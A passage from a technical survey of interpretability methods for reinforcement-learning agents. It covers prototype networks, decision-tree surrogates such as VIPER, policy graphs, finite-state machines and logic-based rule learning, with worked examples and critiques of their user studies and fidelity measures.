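ProtoX learns its own encoder, distances and weights from the recordings, so it can predict an agent's action even if the agent chose it in a completely different way. Unlike ProtoPNet's prototypes, which are part of the calculation they explain, ProtoX's prototypes are part of a separate model trained to predict what the agent does.

The three braking rules from the start show how this could mislead a user. Suppose that in every recorded lap, the car is fast when it comes within 40 metres of a bend, but never so fast that it is 2 seconds away before then. All three rules then produce the same recordings. ProtoX would learn the same prototypes and give the same explanation for each rule, even though the cars would behave differently on a slow approach. The user would need recordings in which the rules lead to different actions, since more prototypes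 or higher fidelity on the same laps would not help.

One way to close the gap between explanation and policy is to have the policy itself choose actions by comparing states with prototypes. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, select prototypes for such a policy automatically from its recorded data.

### Whether people see the same similarities

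Even a faithful prototype is useful only if people can see why a new state resembles it. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that ProtoPNet's similarity scores can differ from a person's judgement. They added noise, too faint for people to notice, that made the network match a prototype of a bird's head to another bird's stomach while still naming the species correctly. In a more realistic test, they trained the network with compressed photographs for half of the species. When they replaced a compressed test photograph with the original, which looks much the same to a person, the similarity scores dropped sharply. The network had learned to rely on traces of compression, and the matching pictures did not reveal this.

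*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four methods, including ProtoPNet, in 19 studies with 50 participants each. Participants who saw one prediction at a time with its matching patches believed 73.2% of ProtoPNet's correct predictions, but also 53.6% of its wrong ones. When asked to pick the correct prediction from four, participants succeeded 54.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Their ratings of how similar the patches looked did not correlate significantly with the network's scores.

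*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that these studies relied on people's ratings of vague qualities, which are unreliable, and that the questionnaires hid the similarity scores and separated the prototypes by species, which is not how such networks use them. These objections weaken the result on similarity ratings more than the finding that people believed about half of the wrong predictions, although showing the scores might have made some mistakes easier to spot.

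*This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) surveys 53 papers on networks that compare parts of an input with prototypes. It describes the mismatch between human and computed similarity as unsolved and reports that separate training runs can produce different prototypes. If that happens with ProtoX, two users could receive different sets of scenarios for the same agent, both with high fidelity.

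ProtoX's users would have a harder task than people comparing birds, because ProtoX is designed to match states that look different, such as a pipe and a hole, and users have to work out what those states have in common. The paper's main text reports no test with users. In such a test, people could look at the 17 prototypes for the first Mario level and predict what the agent will do at an obstacle that appears in none of the pictures.

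## Making a policy act through prototypes: PW-Net and its successors

ProtoX is a separate model that imitates a policy, so it can predict the policy's action correctly but for different reasons. One remedy is to use the prototypes to compute the action itself. Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023) do this in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* with a Prototype-Wrapper Network, or PW-Net. It keeps most of a trained policy's network and replaces the last layer with comparisons to a few examples that people have picked.

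### Replacing the last layer

The networks in question have two parts. An encoder turns the state $s$ into about a hundred numbers, $z$, and a final layer turns these into actions by taking weighted sums:

$$\pi(s) = W f_{\text{enc}}(s) + b$$

PW-Net keeps the encoder unchanged and replaces $W$ and $b$ with a set of prototypes. For *Car Racing* these stand for "left turn", "right turn", "accelerate" and "brake", according to Ecosyste.ms' *Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net)*, a copy of the notes that accompany the code. Each prototype $j$ for action $i$ has its own small network $h_{i,j}$, which transforms $z$ before the comparison. The similarity $\text{sim}_{i,j}$ between the transformed $z$ and the prototype follows ProtoPNet's formula, $\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}$, where $d$ is the distance between them and $\epsilon$ is tiny. Similarity falls quickly with distance, so one close match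 outweighs several loose ones. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, the similarity is $\log(1/\epsilon)$, or about 9.2, at $d = 0$ and 4.6 at $d = 0.1$. At $d = 1$ it is about $\log 2 = 0.69$, almost regardless of $\epsilon$.

Each action is a weighted sum of the similarities to its prototypes:

$$a_i = \sum_j W'_{i,j}\,\text{sim}_{i,j}$$

The designers fix the weights $W'$ in advance so that the car steers left when its state resembles the "left turn" prototype. In an invented example, the car enters a gentle left bend. Steering ranges from −1 (full left) to +1 (full right).

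| Prototype | Distance | Similarity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 0.5 | 1.61 | −0.5 | −0.80 to steering |
| Right turn | 3 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.05 to steering |
| Accelerate | 1 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.35 to the accelerator |
| Brake | 2 | 0.22 | 0.5 | 0.11 to the brake |

The car steers left at 0.75 with a little power. The explanation is that this moment looks most like the left-turn picture and next most like the acceleration picture.

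Only the small networks $h_{i,j}$ have to learn anything. Kenny and colleagues train them to reproduce the actions of the original agent.

### What "interpretable by design" covers

Kenny and colleagues call PW-Net "interpretable-by-design", while Vamshi and Yang call its explanations post-hoc because it starts from an already trained agent. Both descriptions are fair. PW-Net's last step is interpretable because anyone with the similarities and the weights can recompute the action by hand. The action also depends on the prototypes, so deleting the only brake prototype would leave the car unable to brake.

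The user cannot see why the current state is at distance 2 from the brake prototype rather than 0.5. That distance depends on the encoder, which is as opaque as before, and on the small networks, which determine what counts as similar.

Training rewards those small networks only for matching the original agent's actions, so they are free to discard much of the information in $z$. The old policy's brake output was a weighted sum of the numbers in $z$, and if $h$ is a single linear layer, it could compute exactly that sum and drop everything else. The distance to the brake prototype would then measure only how far the old brake output is from its value in the picture. "It braked because this looks like the braking picture" would mean "it braked because the old network's brake output was about as high as in the picture", and a user would learn nothing about bends or speed. One could test how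 near a trained wrapper comes to this extreme case by altering the picture in ways that people can or cannot notice and watching the similarity, as Hoffmann and colleagues did with ProtoPNet.

The wrapped policy is also a new policy, and it does not always choose the same action as the original. Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco, in *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*, found that the two agreed in 88.9% of Pong states. If the wrapped policy is in control, the disagreements in the other 11% do not make the explanation wrong, because the similarities to prototypes produce the actions being explained. If the original stays in control, PW-Net is only a surrogate, and in about one state in nine it explains an action the original did not choose.

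Kenny and colleagues also tested PW-Net with users, comparing it with standard explanation methods and an unexplained black box. People with PW-Net performed better at the task, and their trust in the agent was closer to what it deserved.

### Sharing prototypes between actions

Designers who pick prototypes by hand have to guess which situations matter for the policy's decisions. Shared-PW-Net, by Borzillo and colleagues, instead learns its prototypes and lets several actions share one. Sharing makes sense for driving on a track, where a sharp bend may call for both steering and braking.

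Shared-PW-Net keeps a pool of prototypes, and each action has a few slots to fill from it. At the start of training, a slot holds a probability for every prototype in the pool. Over 30 passes through the data, the training procedure sharpens these probabilities until each slot has settled on one prototype. A penalty discourages an action from filling two slots with the same prototype. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the lists of probabilities in two slots, the penalty is

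$$\frac{\langle q_1, q_2\rangle}{\lVert q_1\rVert\,\lVert q_2\rVert}$$

which is 1 if both have settled on the same prototype and 0 if they have settled on different ones. All the prototypes share one transformation of $z$, and the network learns the weights that link prototypes to actions, which people set in PW-Net. From the tenth pass on, every second pass includes a projection step like ProtoX's.

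The starting positions of the prototypes affected the agent's reward in some set-ups. Borzillo and colleagues collect the states in which the agent takes a given action, sort them into as many clusters as the action has slots, and start the prototypes at the cluster centres. In *Car Racing* the agent can steer and brake at once, so they count a state as a braking state if the agent brakes harder than its average, and treat the other actions the same way. With four prototypes and two slots per action, starting at the cluster centres raised the average reward to 219.2, from 211.5 with a random start. With six prototypes it made hardly any difference, and in *Pong* it helped in only two of four set-ups.

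They also examined the prototypes learned by one version trained for *Car Racing*, which had six prototypes and three slots per action. The steering prototypes showed one left-hand bend and two right-hand bends. The accelerating prototypes showed stretches of road without pronounced curves. The braking prototypes showed approaches to a bend, and two of the three were the same right-hand bends used for steering.

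A user could reasonably conclude from this that the car brakes more readily for right-hand bends than for left-hand ones. That may be true, or the third picture may also apply to left-hand bends. Borzillo and colleagues did not test such conclusions against the car's driving, and they ran no user study.

### Choosing the prototypes first

Shared-PW-Net learns its prototypes while it learns to drive. Vamshi and Yang's *principal prototype analysis* instead picks the prototypes first, then trains the wrapper.

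They first run the trained agent, store the encoder's output $z$ for every state, and label each state with its dominant action. In *Pong*, the label is the action itself. In *Car Racing*, they compare the strengths of accelerating, braking, steering left and steering right, and use the strongest as the label.

A one-layer network then converts each $z$ into a list of 50 numbers, which we can think of as a position on a map. Two losses determine where the states end up. For the first, each label has a *proxy*, a movable point that stands for all the states with that label. The *proxy-anchor loss* draws states towards their own proxy and pushes the rest away. For one proxy $\theta$, it is

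$$\log\Big(1+\sum_{z \in Z^+} e^{\alpha(d(z,\theta)-m)}\Big) + \log\Big(1+\sum_{z \in Z^-} e^{-\alpha(d(z,\theta)-m)}\Big)$$

where $Z^+$ contains the states with the proxy's label, $Z^-$ contains the others, and $d(z,\theta)$ is the distance on the map. The margin $m$ sets how close is close enough, and a large $\alpha$ concentrates the training on the states that are most out of place. (In the paper, the signs in the two exponents are the other way round, which would drive states away from their own proxy. The accompanying text describes the behaviour given here, so this is presumably a slip.)

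If this were the only loss, it could squash all the braking states together and lose the differences between them. The second loss, the *manifold loss*, preserves some of the original layout. It assumes that states lie on a curved surface that is nearly flat over short distances, as the Earth is to a person standing on it. The algorithm starts from a randomly chosen state and adds its neighbours one by one, keeping each for as long as a flat three-dimensional sheet still fits them all well. It then scores how similar state $i$ is to state $j$:

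$$s' = \frac{1}{(1+o^2)^{N_\alpha}\,(1+p)^{N_\beta}}$$

$o$ is how far state $i$ lies off the sheet around state $j$, and $p$ is how far apart they are along it. With $N_\alpha = 4$ and $N_\beta = 0.5$, values that Vamshi and Yang use in their tests, two states one unit apart along the sheet have a similarity of 0.71, while two states separated by one unit off the sheet have a similarity of 0.06. The loss pushes the distance between two states on the map toward $2(1-s)$, where $s$ is the average of their similarities in both directions. The first pair should therefore be about 0.6 apart on the map and the second about 1.9.

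After 200 passes through the data, Vamshi and Yang take the recorded state nearest to each proxy as the prototype for that proxy's label. They then hold these prototypes fixed and train a PW-Net that uses them.

### Equal rewards, different actions

Vamshi and Yang compared the wrapped policies by the reward they earned. In *BipedalWalker*, the policy controls a simulated two-legged robot, and in *Lunar Lander* it has to land a spacecraft safely. The third column shows results for a version of PW-Net that learns its prototypes at the same time as everything else.

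| Task | Principal prototype analysis | PW-Net | Prototypes learned jointly | Original policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | 220.9 | 220.7 | −10.2 | 219.6 |
| Pong | 15.0 | 10.7 | 8.6 | 12.1 |
| BipedalWalker | 312.1 | 308.3 | 197.9 | 312.3 |
| Lunar Lander | 218.0 | 216.4 | 131.0 | 214.8 |

These agents lose essentially no reward when they act through automatically chosen prototypes, so a readable policy need not be a worse one. The comparison with hand-picked prototypes is weaker than it looks. For *Car Racing* and Pong, Vamshi and Yang took PW-Net's figures from the 2023 paper because they could not reproduce the prototypes that people had chosen. For the other two tasks, they approximated hand-picked prototypes by finding the recorded example nearest to an idealised action, such as one control at full strength and the rest at zero.

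The −10.2 for joint learning probably reflects one implementation more than the idea itself. Borzillo and colleagues tested a similar variant under the same name, with the same pre-trained driver, and it scored 112.1. Their Shared-PW-Net, which also learns its prototypes during training, scored 219.4, against 218.4 for the original policy. Vamshi and Yang do not include Shared-PW-Net in their comparison.

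Policies that earn similar rewards can still act differently, as in the comparison with VIPER. In *Car Racing*, Borzillo and colleagues also measured the squared difference between each wrapper's actions and the original policy's. It was 0.44 for Shared-PW-Net and 0.06 for PW-Net, although the two earned nearly the same reward. Two weaker variants both earned about 112, but their squared differences were 344 and 2.9.

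The rewards also give some evidence of how much the decisions depend on the prototype pictures. In two further tasks, a humanoid that has to stand up and a swinging arm called *Acrobot*, nobody had picked prototypes by hand, so Vamshi and Yang used the average of the states with each label as PW-Net's prototypes. These averages did about as well as the carefully chosen states. For the humanoid, they earned 74,980 against 75,113, a difference well within the reported uncertainty of over 800. If almost any prototype will do, the small networks must account for most of the performance. In *Car Racing*, however, prototypes at the centres of simple clusters earned −1.6. The choice of prototype therefore affects reward much more in some tasks than in others.

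### Predicting when the car will fail

For users, it matters more whether the pictures help them anticipate what the policy will do. Vamshi and Yang recruited two groups of 25 people for a study with *Car Racing*. One group saw the automatically chosen prototypes. The other read that the car had learned from millions of simulations to complete the track as fast as possible, and that no explanation was available.

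Both groups then rated the same 20 scenarios on a five-point scale for whether the car would drive safely. Ten came from the standard game, and the car had driven safely in all of them. The other ten came from a modified version with new types of road and red obstacles, and the car had failed in all of them.

The groups gave similar ratings in the familiar scenarios. In the unfamiliar ones, people who had seen the prototypes gave more accurate ratings, while the control group tended to overestimate the car's safety. Vamshi and Yang plot the ratings but report no averages or significance tests, so it is unclear how large the benefit is or whether it is due to chance.

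A bigger problem with the design is that every familiar scene was safe and every unfamiliar one ended in failure. Someone who had seen four pictures of ordinary grey track could get a perfect score by marking anything new, such as a red obstacle, as unsafe, without knowing when or why this policy brakes. A handful of random screenshots might have taught the same lesson. Because the control group saw no pictures, the study cannot separate the effect of prototypes from the effect of seeing what normal driving looks like.

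The test would have been much more informative if it had included unfamiliar scenes in which the car copes and familiar ones in which it fails. Asking people what the car would do next would also have revealed much more, because a person can correctly expect trouble at a red obstacle without knowing whether the car will brake, swerve or drive straight into it.

### Hand-picked and automatic pictures

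Participants also rated how well each prototype represented its action, from 1 to 5. For accelerating, the automatic prototype did about as well as the hand-picked one. For the other actions, participants slightly preferred the hand-picked prototypes. Vamshi and Yang consider these differences marginal and worth accepting to save human effort.

These ratings may favour pictures that match people's expectations over pictures that show how the policy behaves. Someone choosing a picture for "brake" will look for a moment when a sensible driver would brake, and participants will recognise it for the same reason. If the policy brakes at shadows, the hand-picked picture won't show that. An automatically chosen picture comes from the middle of the states in which the policy braked, so an odd-looking one may be a useful warning. Finding out which kind is better would require testing which helps people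 predict the policy's actions more accurately.

Automatic selection is most clearly useful where people cannot choose prototypes themselves. The humanoid, for example, has 17 controls, and its state is a long list of physical quantities. But users have the same difficulty making sense of the chosen state. Vamshi and Yang ran their user study only on *Car Racing*, so it is still unknown whether anybody can learn something from a humanoid prototype.

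### One picture for every kind of braking

Principal prototype analysis produces one prototype per action, even if the policy takes that action in different scenarios. A car may brake for a hairpin, a slower car ahead or a patch of oil. All three kinds of state have the label "brake", so the loss pulls them towards a single proxy, and the user sees only the state nearest to it. If the car brakes mostly for hairpins, that state will probably be a hairpin. The user then has no reason to expect the car to brake for oil. It may still do so correctly, with the explanation that the oil resembles a hairpin.

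Vamshi and Yang tried using more prototypes in two tasks. The walking robot's reward rose with the number of prototypes and then levelled off. In Pong it rose at first and then fell, which they attribute to noise in the encoding of the images. However, they chose the number by its effect on reward, and a second picture of braking could help a user even if it did not raise the reward. Shared-PW-Net's three slots per action come closer to what a user needs, but the slots may not hold different scenarios, because the penalty only requires the prototypes to differ and two of them could show much the same bend.

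The labels also lose information. Suppose the car enters a bend with braking at 0.5 and left steering at 0.6. The state is labeled "left", so its braking has no influence on which state becomes the brake prototype. A car that mostly brakes while turning could end up with a brake prototype drawn from the few moments when it braked in a straight line.

Labelling by magnitude also discards direction. Vamshi and Yang take the absolute value of each control before comparing them, so a robot's knee that bends with full force gets the same label as one that straightens with full force. The prototype can show only one of the two movements. *Car Racing* avoids this problem because it has separate labels for left and right steering, but the problem remains for a robot with 17 controls. Vamshi and Yang say they want to capture dominant modes of behaviour and not fine differences in control, but the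 direction a leg is about to move is an important difference to someone standing next to the robot.

### Named concepts in a real car

With a picture, the user has to guess what matters in it. Kenny and Shah later worked with engineers at the robotaxi company Motional to replace the pictures with words, and the work appeared in *Nature* in September 2026. Their Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, sits in the middle of a car's planning network and translates its internal numbers into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The last part of the planner then has to use those concepts to decide where to drive, as MIT News explains in *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. The team trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled driving scenes. Tomov (2026) reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that it reduces driving performance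 by less than 1%.

The team tested CW-Net in a real car with a safety driver. The car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped. CW-Net's display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle. The driver's first explanation fitted every stop seen before the cone was removed, but it would have given wrong predictions on any road without cones or with cones elsewhere.

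In another test, the car reliably stopped for a cyclist, but the display showed that the planner was not accounting for the cyclist and that its planned path would have led to a collision. A separate emergency system was doing the braking. Seeing this made the driver more careful around cyclists, a change that clips of successful stops would not have suggested, however many there were. CW-Net explains only the planner, though. It exposed the problem because an expected concept was missing, and the driver had to know about the backup system to make sense of that.

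The team also ran online studies with recordings from Las Vegas. According to The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, one involved nine experts from Motional and 30 other people, and a second analysed 99 participants and compared showing people the concepts with showing them speed and steering information. The explanations improved people's predictions of what the car would do, including during surprising events in the larger study. The second study's comparison is more demanding than Vamshi and Yang's, because the control group also saw useful information.

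Unlike explanations in pictures, explanations in words require someone to choose a list of concepts and label the scenes, and the planner's behavior can be explained only in terms of that list. If a car brakes for a reason that isn't on the list, the display will show the closest listed concepts, and the user may form a confident but wrong idea of what will make it brake next time.

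## Rewriting a policy as rules, trees and graphs

A rule such as "brake if the bend is within 40 metres and speed is above 60 km/h" covers every combination of speed and distance, including ones nobody has recorded. With clips and prototypes, users have to generalise for themselves. A neural network contains no such rule to copy out, so many methods train a *surrogate*, a simpler, readable model that imitates the policy. The user can then look up what the surrogate does in any case, but the policy may act differently.

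### How VIPER builds a decision tree

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests, and each branch ends in an action. The car's tree might first test whether a bend is within 40 metres. If not, the car keeps its speed. If so, a second test, this time of the car's speed, determines whether it brakes.

Fitting such a tree to recorded states and actions from the network's driving fails for the same reason as in the kart-racing experiment. After a small mistake, the tree ends up in states that the network never visited, so the recording has no examples of what to do there.

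VIPER, the method of Bastani and colleagues, uses much the same remedy as that experiment, with the network in the role of the human expert:

1. Run the network and record the states it visits and its action in each.
2. Fit a tree to a sample of these records that favours states where a mistake is costly.
3. Run the tree, record the states it gets into, and look up what the network would do in each.
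4. Add these to the records, draw a new sample and fit a new tree.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for a set number of rounds, then keep the best tree.

The chance that a state enters the sample is proportional to

$$\tilde\ell(s) = V^\pi(s) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

where $V^\pi(s)$ is the return to expect if the network keeps control. The weight is therefore the loss from taking the worst action. In the earlier example, braking for the bend was worth 399 points and accelerating 350, which gives a weight of 49. If the wrong choice on a straight costs only 2 points, the bend is about 25 times as likely to enter the sample.

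For a network that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, this weight equals the HIGHLIGHTS importance score, so VIPER, like HIGHLIGHTS, gives little weight to states that the network has not learned are dangerous.

Weighting the states made the trees much smaller. Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER on Pong with a version of the procedure that treats all mistakes as equally bad:

| Average score (best possible 21) | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with equal weights |
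|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

The number of nodes needed also depends on the task. Three were enough to balance a pole on a moving cart, while a policy for a simulated running robot needed 9,757 and still earned slightly less reward than the network (4,014 against 4,189).

A tree with 769 nodes has 384 tests and 385 end points. A user can follow any one decision from top to bottom, but few people could read the whole tree. There are only three actions, so more than a hundred different paths could easily lead to the paddle moving up. *MoËT* (2019) uses several smaller trees and a gating function that combines them, so the user also has to understand the gating function.

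Researchers have often assumed that people find trees easier to understand. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticises an earlier tree-building method on this point because its developers had not tested it with people.

### Tree size and fidelity

The table gives the sizes needed to reach a given score. Matching the network's actions can take a larger tree, particularly if the tests don't suit the policy. Suppose the car brakes whenever it would reach the bend in under 2 seconds, and the tree can test only speed and distance. On a graph of distance against speed, the policy's boundary is a sloping line, but each test in the tree can only split the graph along a horizontal or vertical line.

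The tree therefore has to approximate the slope with steps. One way is to divide the range of speeds into equal bands and use a single distance threshold in each. If speeds are spread evenly from 0 to 30 metres per second and distances from 0 to 60 metres, the results are:

| Speed bands | Nodes | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 75% |
| 5 | 19 | 95% |
| 25 | 99 | 99% |

Raising the tree's agreement with the policy from 95% to 99% takes about five times as many nodes. The remaining errors all lie close to the boundary where the car starts to brake, so they affect the moments a user is likely to ask about. But with "time to the bend" as an added feature, a tree with three nodes reproduces the policy perfectly. Readability can therefore depend more on the choice of features than on the method that builds the tree.

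### Proving things about the tree

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because computers can check them. For their Pong tree, it took under 3 seconds per state to calculate how far the state could change before the action changed. A leading tool for neural networks, applied to a network trained for the same game, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, still count the lack of rigorous guarantees for neural policies as a major barrier to their use.

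In a simplified Pong, where the opponent is a wall, VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in trials. Bastani and colleagues then wrote the game's physics and the tree as one logical formula and had a program search for a way the tree could lose. The program found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. They added one test at the top of the tree and proved that the repaired tree never loses.

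The original network did not have this fault, so a user who read the tree as an explanation of the network would have expected a failure that does not happen. Likewise, a proof that the repaired tree never loses does not show that the network never loses. Such proofs are useful if the tree replaces the network, but if the network stays in control, users also need to know where the two differ.

As with clips, rare situations may be missing from the records. Even in the 800 games of full Pong that VIPER collected, there was a 45% chance that a situation occurring in one game in 1,000 never appeared, and the weighting cannot help with a state that was not recorded.

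### Answering "when do you brake?"

Users often have a particular question and don't need the whole policy. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents a system that answers questions from people who work alongside a robot. To explain when the robot takes an action, the system finds the states in which the robot does so, describes them with *predicates* (true-or-false statements), shortens the resulting logical formula, and turns it into a sentence. The method works for both hand-written and learned controllers.

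Suppose we describe the car's states with three predicates and find that it behaves as follows:

| Obstacle ahead | Near a bend | Fast | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | brakes |
| yes | yes | no | brakes |
| yes | no | yes | brakes |
| yes | no | no | brakes |
| no | yes | yes | brakes |
| no | yes | no | keeps speed |
| no | no | yes | keeps speed |
| no | no | no | keeps speed |

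Listing all five braking rows would be correct but tedious, so Hayes and Shah shorten the answer with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, which merges rows that differ in only one predicate. The first and fifth rows differ only in whether there is an obstacle, so they merge into "near a bend and fast". Repeated merging reduces the first four rows to "obstacle ahead". The answer becomes "I brake when there is an obstacle ahead, or when I am near a bend and going fast."

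Recordings rarely cover every row. If the car was never slow near a bend, the second and sixth rows are missing, and the algorithm must make an assumption about them. If it fills them in however makes the formula shortest, the answer becomes "when there is an obstacle ahead or I am near a bend", which is wrong for a slow car near a bend. If it instead assumes that the car does not brake in unrecorded cases, the answer becomes "when I am near a bend and going fast, or when there is an obstacle ahead and I am not near a bend". A user could conclude that a slow car near a bend ignores obstacles. Both answers fit every recorded state, but the user can't tell from either one that part of it is a guess.

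The predicates can also be too coarse. With the 2-second rule, the car brakes in some states that are "near a bend and fast" but not in others, and no formula built from these three predicates can tell the two groups apart. Somebody has to supply a better predicate, or train a classifier to recognise one.

### Long answers and short ones

*Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) compared text answers of this kind with PolicyExplainer, a visual system that takes its answers from a decision tree. PolicyExplainer answers "why?" by showing the tests on the path to the chosen action. It answers "why not?" by finding the most similar state in which the policy takes the other action and showing both paths. It answers "when?" by showing the three end points in the tree for a given action that cover the most states.

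Ten computer science students with little or no RL experience used both systems on a small task where a taxi picks up a passenger. They rated the visual explanations as much easier to understand, and several gave up on the text because it was too long. But the study does not show whether pictures or shorter answers would help people predict the policy, because it measured ratings and completion times, and participants could use PolicyExplainer's other charts to make sense of an answer.

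The visual answers to "when?" are shorter partly because they show only the three reasons that cover the most states. If the car brakes for a motorcycle in only a handful of states, that reason will be left out. PolicyExplainer displays how many states an explanation covers, so users can at least tell that other reasons exist.

The trees matched the policy in at least 99% of cases because Mishra and colleagues deliberately fitted them to every available state. That is reasonable for a small taxi grid with a complete list of states. Their third task, choosing drugs for HIV patients, has a continuous range of states, of which they used the 568 they judged most important. High fidelity on those states does not show how well the tree would match the policy on the rest.

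### Graphs of grouped states

Rules and trees show which action a policy takes at one moment, but not what happens next. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) uses *abstract policy graphs* to show both. Each node is a group of states that the policy treats alike, and each arrow gives the probability of moving from one group to another. For example, a graph of a driving policy might show that after braking for a bend, the car steers in 90% of cases and stops in the rest.

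The algorithm first sorts recorded states by the policy's action. It then splits each group on whichever yes-or-no feature makes the most difference to the expected return, and continues until no feature matters much. The importance of a feature is

$$I = (\bar V_0 - \bar V_1)\sqrt{p_0\,p_1}$$

where $\bar V_0$ and $\bar V_1$ are the average values of the states without and with the feature, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the proportions of such states in the group. The sign shows the direction of the effect, and only the size matters for splitting. Suppose an obstacle is present in 20% of braking states and lowers their value by 40 points. Its importance is 40 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 16. A motorcycle close behind lowers the value by 100 points but is present in one braking state in 1,000, so its importance is only 3.2. If the algorithm stops splitting at 5, the motorcycle will never get a group of its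 own, although it matters more than the obstacle whenever it is there.

Topin and Veloso tested the method on made-up manufacturing tasks in which an agent has to produce some items before it can make others. A task with 15 items has 32,768 states. Given only 10% of the states that an agent could act in, the algorithm identified whether a feature mattered in a given state with more than 93% accuracy. Given 80%, its accuracy was 98.7%. This is encouraging because it tests generalisation to new states. However, if most items are irrelevant at any given moment, always answering "irrelevant" would also score well, and the paper doesn't report that baseline.

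The graphs stayed small as the tasks grew to more than a billion states. They also predicted later actions correctly when actions had certain outcomes. When outcomes were random, accuracy fell steadily for predictions further ahead. The graph can mislead users because it assumes that the next group depends only on the current one. For example, if the car always steers after braking for a bend and always stops after braking for an obstacle, a graph that puts both kinds of braking in one group makes the next action look random.

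### Machines that expose memory

Some policies also depend on the past. A car that has passed a sign warning of ice should still drive carefully when the sign is out of view. Recurrent networks keep a memory, a list of numbers that they update at every step, so the same picture can lead to different actions.

*Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) converts a recurrent policy network into a *Moore machine*, which has a fixed set of memory states, each with its own action. The latest observation determines which state the machine moves to next. In the ice example, the sign would move the car from a "normal" state to a "careful" one, where it would stay until a later observation moved it back.

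To get the machine, they train a small network to compress the memory into a few units that can each be only −1, 0 or 1, and then to reconstruct the original numbers from those units. A second network does the same for the observations. They insert both networks into the policy and retrain it briefly if its performance has dropped. Then they run the policy and record every transition between the compressed states. A standard algorithm then merges logically equivalent states.

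A perfect Pong player was reduced to a machine with 3 memory states and 10 kinds of observation. The machine's structure suggested that the player reacts to the screen and does not need memory. By contrast, the machine for a Bowling player followed a fixed sequence of moves regardless of what was on the screen.

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found these small machines hard to interpret because the merging had put frames that a person would see as unrelated into the same state. They looked instead in the original large machines for *decision points*, the memory states from which different observations lead to different next states. They then kept only one branch at a decision point and checked whether the policy still scored as well.

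| Task | Memory states | Decision points | Decision points left after pruning | States in the smallest machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 384 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Pac-Man | 728 | 43 | 0 | 21 |
| Space Invaders | 1,700 | 102 | 0 | 30 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,426 | 195 | 184 | 41 |

In all seven Atari games studied, every decision point could be removed without lowering the score, leaving a fixed list of moves that doesn't depend on the screen. Pong therefore has two readable machines that play equally well, one that uses only the screen and one that uses only memory.

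The original policy could be using either the picture on the screen or the number of moves so far. The games were deterministic, and when every game unfolds in the same way, the two carry the same information. To find out which the policy uses, one would have to change the game, for example by moving the ball. The machines can't show this because they contain only transitions that came up in the recorded runs.

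### Learning rules with logic programming

The methods of Hayes and Shah and of Topin and Veloso both need features already in yes-or-no form, such as "within 40 metres". *Inductive logic programming* can find the thresholds itself and learn rules about any object of a given type. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to recordings of trained agents. People first write the vocabulary, including predicates such as "vehicle X is closer than distance D". For each recorded state, the learning program receives the predicates that are true, the action the agent took and the actions it did not take. It then searches for the shortest set of rules that reproduces the agent's choices.

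For a simulated car at a junction, the rules mostly linked speed to the distance of crossing vehicles, and the car accelerated only if none was in the way. In a second task, two robots carried shelves around a warehouse. One learned rule was to turn right when the robot was carrying a shelf due for delivery and a delivery point was to the east, which makes sense. Another was to move forward when the robot was carrying such a shelf and the other robot was to the east. This rule is just as easy to read, but the reason for it is not obvious.

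To measure how well the rules describe the agent, Veronese and colleagues use the *activation rate*:

$$\alpha(a) = \frac{\text{times the agent took action } a \text{ and the rules call for } a}{\text{times the agent took action } a}$$

In the warehouse, the overall rate rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. Even the final rules failed to account for most of what the robots did, although they look like a complete description. They were more reliable for picking up and putting down shelves than for moving. When Veronese and colleagues applied the rules to recordings from larger warehouses, the rates for movement fell, while the rate for handling shelves stayed fairly high.

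Even a rule with a high activation rate could mislead users, because the rate does not count false alarms. Suppose the car brakes 200 times and the rule "brake if a bend is within 40 metres" applies in 150 of those cases. The rule's activation rate is 75%. If the rule also applies at 500 moments when the car does not brake, the rate is still 75%, but a user who relied on the rule would wrongly predict braking at all 500.

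Veronese and colleagues propose such measures because they consider user studies subjective and hard to compare. They ran no user studies themselves. However, a study could be objective if participants predicted the robots' next moves and researchers counted the correct answers.

### Summaries for teams of agents

With several agents, users also need to know which agents do which tasks, and in what order. This is harder to work out when each agent follows its own policy and sees only its surroundings. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng summarise each run with a *Hasse diagram*. Each node is a task, labelled with the agents that completed it, and an arrow means that one task came before another.

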